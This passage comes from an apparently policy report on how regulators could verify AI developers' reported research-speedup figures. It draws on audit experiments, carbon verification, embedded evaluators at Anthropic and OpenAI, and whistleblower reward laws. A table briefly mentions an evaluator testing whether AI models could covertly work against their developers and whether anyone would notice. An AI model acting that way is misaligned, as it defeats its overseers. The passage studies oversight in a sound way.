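Random selection matters because a company can prepare for a measurement if it knows the date. It would also keep Larkmoor from hiding its heaviest agent work by moving it out of the month that the regulator measures. Other comparisons use figures that Larkmoor prepared for a different reader, such as the forecasts it uses to decide how many chips to buy. Larkmoor has a reason to keep those forecasts accurate, because it would plan its spending badly if it relied on a low figure invented for the regulator.

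Outsiders can also test the models that a developer sells, much as the engineers tested cars that anyone could buy. If models start improving by much more with each release, a report of little speedup looks doubtful. But the developer chooses what to release and when, and the models that matter most for its research may never go on sale. Outsiders can't independently test those models. METR's evaluators came closest to doing so at Anthropic, but the company could decline to show them things.

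The cases also differ in the size of the gap. Vehicle A's emissions on the road were at least 30 times its laboratory result, so even a crude instrument would have exposed the difference. If Larkmoor reports 1.5 when its best estimate is 2.5, the gap is less than twofold, which is within METR's uncertainty at Anthropic. An outside measurement could justify investigating such a report, but it could hardly prove that Larkmoor had understated the figure. The proof would have to come from memos and messages, as it did at Volkswagen.

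CARB could also withhold approval for Volkswagen's new models, a power no state AI regulator has. Volkswagen gave false explanations for more than a year while it could still sell its cars. An employee told the truth within weeks of a meeting where the company's supervisors discussed the threat to the 2016 models. An AI developer needs no state approval to use or release a model, so California could respond to an evasive answer only by investigating or suing. Legislators could give the regulator a milder version of CARB's power by treating an unexplained gap as if the speedup had crossed the threshold for an audit. Larkmoor would then face the audit it was trying to avoid until it explained why its agents used ten times as much computing time outside the trial.

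## Outside auditors: the Gujarat experiment, emissions verification and AI audits

If the regulator ordered an audit of Larkmoor, the result would depend partly on who chose the auditor. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has an incentive to be lenient. A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing that incentive.

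### Auditors whom the polluters paid

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought government inspections were failing, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The rules were strict on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify an inaccurate auditor.

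But the plant picked the auditor and paid it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that many audits sold for less than it would have cost to take the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the business said 10,000 to 15,000 would buy a report. The board thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry sued to abolish the audits because the board never followed them up, but lost.

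### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions. A random half of the plants stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the board changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
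- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old system and found that the auditors there had often been wrong. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

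The colleges also found some plants that were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, a mistake no client would have paid for. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down an unremarkable number than to take and document a sample.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties if auditors reported accurately. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

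Some false reporting survived. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%. The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody checks the readings. Checks are weak if auditors can still win clients with a reputation for leniency. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the sampling has a reason to skip it, even if the plant didn't choose the auditor. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

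An AI regulator could also look for the warning sign of readings clustered just under the limit. Eight developers filing every quarter would produce only 32 speedup figures a year, too few for a firm statistical test. But if a speedup of 2 triggered an audit and most of the figures were 1.8 or 1.9, an examiner would know to check those figures first.

### What an auditor does with a figure

Gujarat's auditors were supposed to take their own measurements, but auditors more often test a figure that the company has already calculated. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor first works out where the figure could be wrong and how large an error would matter to its readers. The auditor then examines the company's controls, checking at Larkmoor, for example, whether an employee can change a project's start date without the change being recorded. Finally, the auditor recalculates the figure from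 the company's records and compares a sample of those records with independent evidence, such as a supplier's invoice.

In a limited assurance review, the auditor mostly just asks questions and compares figures. For example, if Larkmoor reports that its agents did no more work than last quarter but its computing bill doubled, the auditor asks why.

An auditor who checks a small sample can miss errors entirely. If 5% of Larkmoor's project records have the wrong start date, a random sample of 20 records has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95 to the 20th power). The auditor needs to sample 59 records to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if only 1% of the records are wrong.

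Sampling from a list can't reveal what the company left off it, such as the unreleased model that Larkmoor omitted from one of its filings. Auditors therefore also start from something outside the list, like the number of chips the company bought, and check whether the records account for it.

### Carbon accounts in Europe and China

In the European Union's emissions trading system, power plants and factories must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They usually calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. A plant that burns 100,000 tonnes of coal, with 25 gigajoules of energy in each tonne, uses 2.5 million gigajoules. At 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, it emits 236,500 tonnes. If it understated the energy content by 4%, it would hand over 9,460 fewer allowances and save about €710,000 at a price of €75 each.

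A private verifier must check the report every year and give reasonable assurance. The tolerance for error is 5% of the total for most sites and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, as the plants in Gujarat did, but the European system has other protections. The regulator approves the calculation method before the year starts, and national accreditation bodies inspect the verifiers, partly by watching them at work. If an operator has no satisfactory verified report, the regulator makes its own cautious estimate of the emissions, so the operator gains nothing by keeping records that nobody can check. A company that hands over too few allowances pays a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still owes the allowances.

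China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021 with more than 2,000 power companies, shows how such a default can backfire. A plant that didn't test the carbon content of its coal had to assume a value well above that of typical coal. Laboratory reports showing the typical value were therefore worth a lot of money, and some people forged them. In March 2022 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment named four firms that had tested coal, advised plants or verified their reports. It accused them of offences including altering test reports, helping to prepare false coal samples, and treating verification as a formality.

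Provincial governments generally hired the verifiers, so who paid them doesn't explain this. But firms could sell advice to power companies and also take on verification work, and a verifier who reads documents in an office can't tell a forged laboratory report from a real one. The ministry cut the default value by 8% that month, which made forgery less profitable. Rules that took effect in 2024 bar a firm from both preparing and verifying emissions reports in the same province, and set fines of up to ten times the illegal gains. A rule that assumes the worst about missing evidence will still encourage companies to invent the evidence unless someone like Gujarat's engineers repeats the tests.

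### The audits in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act

From 2028, the Illinois audit will assess whether a developer has substantially complied with the state's act. The auditor will also examine the developer's internal controls, list material deviations and recommend improvements, according to Cooley. The auditor must have relevant expertise and none of the specified conflicts of interest. The audit report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Cooley warns that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to the process. A developer following this advice might send its most awkward analyses through its lawyers, which may keep auditors from reading them.

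The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that is still in committee, would create two separate checks.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough to limit catastrophic risk? |
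| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends the government a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce, at the same time |
| Conflicts of interest | Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result | The Under Secretary licenses only verifiers that have shown independence from the AI industry |
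| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results | The lead partner certifies that the report is accurate, omits nothing material and is free of conflicts |

Auditors and verifiers would both have a right to the records, systems and staff they reasonably need. A developer could require a compliance auditor to read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking. It could impose only narrower limits on a licensed verifier, who would have to describe any material limit in the report. A very large developer that refused its verifier access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Anthropic was free to drop METR's check on its computing power midway through, but under this rule that might well have been a violation.

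Verifiers face lighter sanctions. The bill forbids them to knowingly make misrepresentations, but the penalty is loss of the licence, with no fine. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a statute that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. The practical case for immunity is that no insurer would cover a small nonprofit for a billion-dollar disaster, so few organisations would apply for a licence without immunity. But accounting firms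 take care partly because investors can sue them, and a licensed AI verifier would face little risk of punishment except from the Under Secretary.

Compared with the Gujarat reforms, the bill is strong on access and weak on incentives. The developer would still choose the verifier and negotiate the fee, and nobody's pay would depend on accuracy. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, which resembles a repeat reading, but the bill doesn't require these orders to be random or frequent.

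Neither the Illinois audit nor the FRONTIER Act's checks would test a speedup figure. If Larkmoor's framework doesn't mention the speed of research, a compliance auditor can truthfully report that the company followed it, whether or not the 1.2 in the summary sent to the regulator is accurate. The Illinois auditor has slightly more room because the act it checks compliance with also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but no rule requires the auditor to recalculate anything. The quickest fix would be for the Under Secretary, who has the power to set minimum requirements for assessments, to add the figure to them.

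### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have given outsiders access without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The company has started with METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on less generous terms.

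Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, "Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic"). It can require redactions, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether they affected the findings. For its speedup assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies supply access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

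These reviews can change what a developer publishes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it asked the company more than two dozen questions and read passages left out of the public version. METR criticised the argument about automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the published text.

OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November 2026, as described by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

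| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a second test of its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The same, but OpenAI can't redact a finding just for being unfavourable. Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
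| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Redactions on request, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

The terms are public in unusual detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, unpaid, and that OpenAI will cover the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain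 the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's terms.

None of the four projects covers the speed of research. If one did, the ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious obstacle, because those models matter most to research speed. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. No government body is on the distribution list, so California's regulator would have to rely on the public version.

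### Auditing a speedup filing

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify particular claims a developer makes, as auditors do in other industries. That approach suits a speedup filing, because some of its statements are much easier to test than others. For example, Larkmoor might file 1.6 for the quarter when its team had estimates of 2.5, 1.6 and 1.2, and list the other two.

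| Statement in the filing | Records to test | What the auditor could say |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used 30% of research computing power | Job logs, chip inventory, cloud bills | Reasonable assurance, once the regulator has defined agent work |
| Researchers produced 6.25 times as much code as before agents | The code archive, with dates and authors | Reasonable assurance on the count, but a judgment on what the team discarded as padding |
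| The method on file gives 1.6 | The calculation and its earlier versions | Reasonable assurance on the inputs and arithmetic |
| Executives received no estimates except those listed | Email, board slides, interviews | Limited assurance, because a deleted slide may leave no trace |
| Larkmoor's best estimate is 1.6 | All of the above | Whether a competent expert could hold that view on this evidence |

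The computing-power figure shows how the tests fit together. Larkmoor's job logs record 100 million chip-hours of research in the quarter, 30 million of them labeled "agent". The auditor counts 50,000 research chips, which could have supplied 110.4 million chip-hours in 92 days. The missing 10.4 million might be repairs and idle time, or a cluster missing from the logs. If agents used all of it, their share was 37%, rather than the 30% in the logs.

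Next the auditor samples 100 jobs from the 70 million chip-hours that Larkmoor labelled as human work, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen. In ten of them, an agent had started the job and a researcher had only approved it. If that rate holds for the rest, another 7 million chip-hours belong to agents, and agents' share could be as high as 43%. The regulator has to define human work before the quarter begins, including whether a researcher's approval is enough.

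Logs can't fully verify Larkmoor's figure of 1.6. Larkmoor got it by adjusting its productivity figure for scarce chips, and it based the size of the adjustment on a single episode of hiring. An auditor can confirm that the hiring happened and that progress rose by 40%, but not that agents affect research the way new staff do.

Auditors do sign opinions on estimates this uncertain. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will go bad, and its auditor tests the method, calculates its own range and compares last year's estimate with what borrowers did. That last step disciplines the bank because its errors eventually become visible. A speedup estimate can't be checked this way, since nobody can observe the same quarter without AI. The auditor could at least compare the figure with forecasts that can be checked, such as Larkmoor's expected completion dates for its projects.

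The margin of error an auditor allows would also have to vary. Europe's 5% is sensible for a share of computing power but far too narrow for the speedup itself, since METR could not rule out any value from 1.3 to 3 after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. An honest auditor would give firm assurance on the records and the list of estimates, and would describe the 1.6 figure as one defensible reading of them.

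### Government examiners or private verifiers

Critics of embedded evaluators doubt that a private body can do this job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also rejects the comparison with banking, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't send the examiner away.

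The point about revocable access is the strongest of these, and METR's experience supports it. A statute could fix this without replacing METR by giving private verifiers a legal right to the records, as the FRONTIER Act would. Verifiers' closeness to the companies is harder to fix. Few people can judge a claim about frontier research, and most of them have worked at the companies or know people who do. They would have the same ties if the government hired them.

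Public examiners have failed as well. Gujarat introduced private audits because a court thought government inspections weren't working. Federal Reserve supervisors recorded many weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had been too slow to force the bank to fix them. Examiners' reports on banks are also confidential, so outsiders can't dispute them, whereas METR's redacted report on Anthropic has at least let other people argue about its method.

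The practical difficulty for either side is that hardly any market for AI verification exists. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this. Its requirement to hire a verifier would start only a year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with capacity to take on work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they seem. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms, and more of them volunteered for the experiment than it could use. In AI, by contrast, the same organization, METR, is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If three verifiers shared eight clients, each verifier would depend heavily on two or three clients, and random assignment would give a developer the same verifier every few quarters. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

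The shortage is small in absolute terms. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at eight developers would take 880 person-weeks a year, or about 19 full-time staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly, which would require more people, but still far fewer than a bank regulator employs.

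Dividing the work along the lines of the Gujarat experiment looks better than relying only on private verifiers or only on government inspectors. Private verifiers would do most of the assessments, because they already have the staff. The regulator would assign them and pay them from a levy on developers, so that no developer could reward a verifier for reporting a low figure. A small government team would repeat one assessment in five from the original logs, without notice, and publish how often the results matched. Rival verifiers should not do these repeat checks. With only three firms in the market, a verifier might go easy on a rival that could be checking its own work the next quarter.

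## Whistleblower rewards and qui tam suits

An employee who made a slide knows that it existed, even if somebody deleted it before the audit and the auditor can't recover it. Larkmoor's chief executive read a memo that put the AI research speedup at 2.5 and then filed 1.5. The measurement team already knew the first figure, and the regulatory affairs staff knew the second. Anyone who saw both could tell that the company had understated the speedup, without having to decide which measurement method was best.

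Employees don't necessarily take their concerns to regulators. Volkswagen's engineers complained to their supervisors in 2006 and 2012, but the company was still deceiving regulators in 2015. An engineer who went to the regulator risked a career and had little to gain. A government can reduce that risk by banning retaliation, and it can also pay employees for information. The AI laws and bills ban retaliation, but none offers a reward.

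### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder class actions, because lawyers file one after nearly every sharp fall in a share price. They dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, since those tend to be weak. For each of the 216 remaining cases, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the problem.

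The company's own board or managers uncovered the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases. Employees uncovered 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, uncovered 14.5%. Journalists and industry regulators uncovered 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%.

Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that the company had retaliated by firing them, forcing them out or substantially changing their duties.

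Dyck and colleagues tested whether money makes a difference by comparing healthcare with other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government collect part of what it recovers. Employees uncovered 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for heavy regulation and the number of management layers in an industry. The three informers in the sample whose suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

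The sample excludes undetected frauds and contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the healthcare figure must rest on a handful of people. But the same data show no sign that job protection works by itself. The share of frauds that employees uncovered fell from 18% to 13% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned retaliation at listed companies but offered no reward. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job helps little if colleagues shun the whistleblower or the employer goes bankrupt once the fraud is exposed.

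### What the SEC pays

Congress set up the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The commission must pay people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Whistleblowers in a case together receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, paid from a fund that penalties finance. They can file anonymously through a lawyer but must identify themselves to the SEC before being paid. The SEC generally can't disclose information that could reveal who they are, although a defendant may eventually be entitled to some of it in court.

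The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) put total awards at more than $2.2 billion, including $255 million to 47 people that year. The *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records a fall in annual awards to just over $60 million for 48 people. One of them qualified for an award but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money.

The SEC granted no whistleblower awards in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded another $88 million to 25 people, bringing its total to more than $2.3 billion.

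The programme seems to deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that it had made financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely without significantly raising audit fees, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*

Under the SEC's terms, an employee who exposed one false summary under the state AI laws would get no award. The SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and the state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Without that threshold, an award of 10 to 30 percent of the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, before legal fees. Four false summaries in California could lead to a $4 million fine and an award of $400,000 to $1.2 million.

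An AI researcher may risk more than that. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but an employee can't count on that.

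A legislature could raise the reward without raising the fine by setting a minimum award, say $2 million, and funding it from a levy on developers. It would have to guard the fund against abuse, since an informer could receive twice what the company paid in fines.

Congress has already applied the SEC's model to car safety. Under a 2015 law, employees in the car industry who expose safety violations can receive 10% to 30% of sanctions above $1 million. In 2021 the car safety regulator paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer, Kim Gwang-ho. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had recalled cars with faulty engines too late and given the regulator inaccurate information about the recalls. Kim didn't have to show that anyone had cheated investors or the Treasury, which makes this programme a closer model for AI reports than the SEC's own.

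### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act goes further by letting a private informer sue in the government's name, in what is called a qui tam suit. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The case stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If it does, the informer normally gets 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines and the informer wins, the share is 25% to 30%. On a $10 million overcharge, damages would be $30 million, and the informer would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government took over or $7.5 million to $9 million if it declined.

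The government can end a qui tam suit even after declining to join it. In November 2026, Judge Willett (2026) upheld the dismissal of *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a case about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had first declined to join the case, then asked the court to dismiss it, partly because the claims conflicted with public health policy. An administration that favoured an AI developer could try to end a suit against the developer in the same way.

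The act covers some broken promises as well as inflated bills. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where several staff lacked the required qualifications. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular kinds of therapy and staff. The Supreme Court held that such a bill can be fraudulent even without an express promise to follow the rules, if it describes what the company provided and leaving out the violation makes that description misleading. The broken rule must also be material to the government's decision to pay, which the Court called a demanding test. Labeling a rule a condition of payment doesn't settle whether it is material, and if the government knowingly keeps paying despite a violation, that is strong evidence that it isn't.

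Safety reports mostly fall outside the False Claims Act because they don't ask the government for money. The act also covers hiding a debt to the government, so an employee might argue that the developer had dodged a fine it owed. A DuPont employee tried this after the company allegedly failed to report gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. In *United States ex rel. Simoneaux v. E.I. duPont* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected the argument because a fine that nobody has imposed is not yet a debt.

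A government contract could bring a false report under the False Claims Act. Suppose a federal agency pays Larkmoor $40 million a year for its models, and each monthly invoice certifies that the company's frontier AI reports are accurate. If the person responsible for the invoices knows that the reported 1.5 is false, the certifications are knowingly false. An employee could sue, but would have to prove that the accuracy of the reports mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

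The recovery would depend on how the court measured the loss. Larkmoor would argue that the agency got the working model it ordered and lost nothing. If the court agreed, the company would owe only the penalties, which run from roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per invoice, or less than $350,000 for the year. But some courts treat the entire price as the loss when the government didn't receive what it bargained for. Damages would then be $120 million, and the employee's share would be $18 million to $30 million if the government took over the case.

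Government contractors already certify matters far removed from the goods they sell. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) lists civil-rights certifications among the emerging grounds for liability. Congress could similarly require developers to certify their safety reports in every federal AI contract. That requirement would not cover a developer that sold nothing to the government.

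### Whether informers may sue at all

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, ruled that qui tam suits were unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had sued her employer, Florida Medical Associates, alleging that it exaggerated patients' illnesses to get more money from Medicare. The judge reasoned that Zafirov was exercising a federal officer's power although nobody had appointed her.

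A federal appeals court unanimously vacated that decision on September 1, 2026, holding that informers are not officers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). It sent the case back to the judge to consider the remaining arguments that private suits take executive power away from the President and prevent the President from making sure that the laws are faithfully executed. The government's power to dismiss a suit, which Judge Willett's ruling confirms, is a good answer to both, though perhaps not a complete one.

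The Supreme Court may well take up whether the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are constitutional, and three justices have shown interest in the question. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*, a second appeals court heard arguments in March 2026 over a $1.64 billion award. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes a third appeal, in which the Justice Department is defending the law. Whistleblowers could still sue under the Act in early December 2026.

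An AI law could avoid this risk by copying the SEC's programme, in which the agency brings the case and the informer only receives a payment. A state could also allow qui tam suits for violations of its own AI law, because the arguments in Zafirov's case concern the President's powers, not a governor's.

### What AI employees have now

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
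| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Breaches of any law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of any law; substantial and specific dangers to the public |
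| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees generally | Breaches of any law; substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal AI law |

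None of these pays a reward, so an employee who reports a false figure and keeps the same job gets nothing, however large the fine.

California protects someone who reasonably believes that Larkmoor's summary breaks SB 53 and tells the Attorney General. The engineer who calculates the speedup may not be responsible for safety incidents, though, and so may not count as covered staff under SB 53. Section 1102.5 would cover that engineer, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The SB 53 provision, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, expressly preserves section 1102.5 for employees it does not cover.

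Section 1102.5 doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. New York protects such reports, and Illinois has too since 2025, though Sayidali and colleagues single out New York. The gap in section 1102.5 matters for a false speedup figure because the state clauses on false statements might not cover one that stands alone. An engineer in New York could still be protected for reporting the danger of unexpectedly fast research, if that danger was substantial and specific enough.

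Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, an employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. But its protection is limited, because the part that covers reports of lawbreaking applies only to federal law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that this part would not cover a researcher who reported a breach of California's safety rules. The researcher would have to rely on the bill's clause on reporting dangers, and might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate.

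Some employees could also lose more in shares than in pay. Suppose Larkmoor fires an engineer who earns $400,000 a year, and a court orders her reinstatement 18 months later. Her double back pay would be $1.2 million. If she also lost $3 million in unvested shares, she might not recover them. Gitau and colleagues warn that the law on unvested shares is unsettled.

The bill also leaves out the staff of outside evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, unless the developer pays them. These staff usually work for a separate organisation, but they may see that a company has reported its test results selectively. Similar gaps have blocked whistleblower claims before. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company.

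In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes similar remedies in a wider draft, which would also override for three years state laws on developing AI models. The office's summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no whistleblower protections. If that act displaced SB 53's reporting duties, Californian employees could no longer use SB 53 to report most of the specific breaches it now covers.

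### Leaks, disputed estimates and internal reporting

Developers worry that a reward would encourage staff to hand over trade secrets. OnLabor sees a real trade-off here but prefers the federal bill to California's law because it protects more people and still safeguards employers' legitimate interests. The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers, but not to journalists. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has also protected people who confidentially give secrets to the government solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Someone reporting Larkmoor would need the memo and the filing, not the model or its code. The developers' objection is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often such reports lead to leaks. The objection is stronger if the law also protects going to the press, which Gitau and colleagues favour as a last resort.

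Rewards could also attract bad reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The agency barred five people for repeatedly filing frivolous claims for awards. Handling so many tips is a burden, but an agency can learn to recognise the people who send them in bulk. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of suits were frivolous in healthcare, where rewards were available, than in other industries.

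Disputed estimates are harder to handle than fraud. The member of Larkmoor's team who calculated 2.5 might sincerely believe that a filing of 1.2 is a lie, even though a colleague had good reasons for choosing 1.2. A regulator could spend months on a disagreement about method. If the law required the company to list every estimate that reached an executive, the filing would already include the 2.5 and the employee would have nothing to expose. The reward could then go to people who reported facts, such as a missing estimate, a deleted slide or an instruction to change the result.

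An informer might also delay reporting so that the fine grows. If a penalty rose by $1 million a day, each month of delay could add $3 million to $9 million to an award on the SEC's scale. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and it did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It reduced four other awards because the informer had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

Business groups argue that rewards draw employees away from a company's own reporting system, so the company can't fix a mistake before it leads to a lawsuit. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) recommends capping awards at $15 million, and at 10% of the recovery for anyone who skips the internal system. The National Whistleblower Center (2019), by contrast, argues that the act strongly encourages effective compliance programmes.

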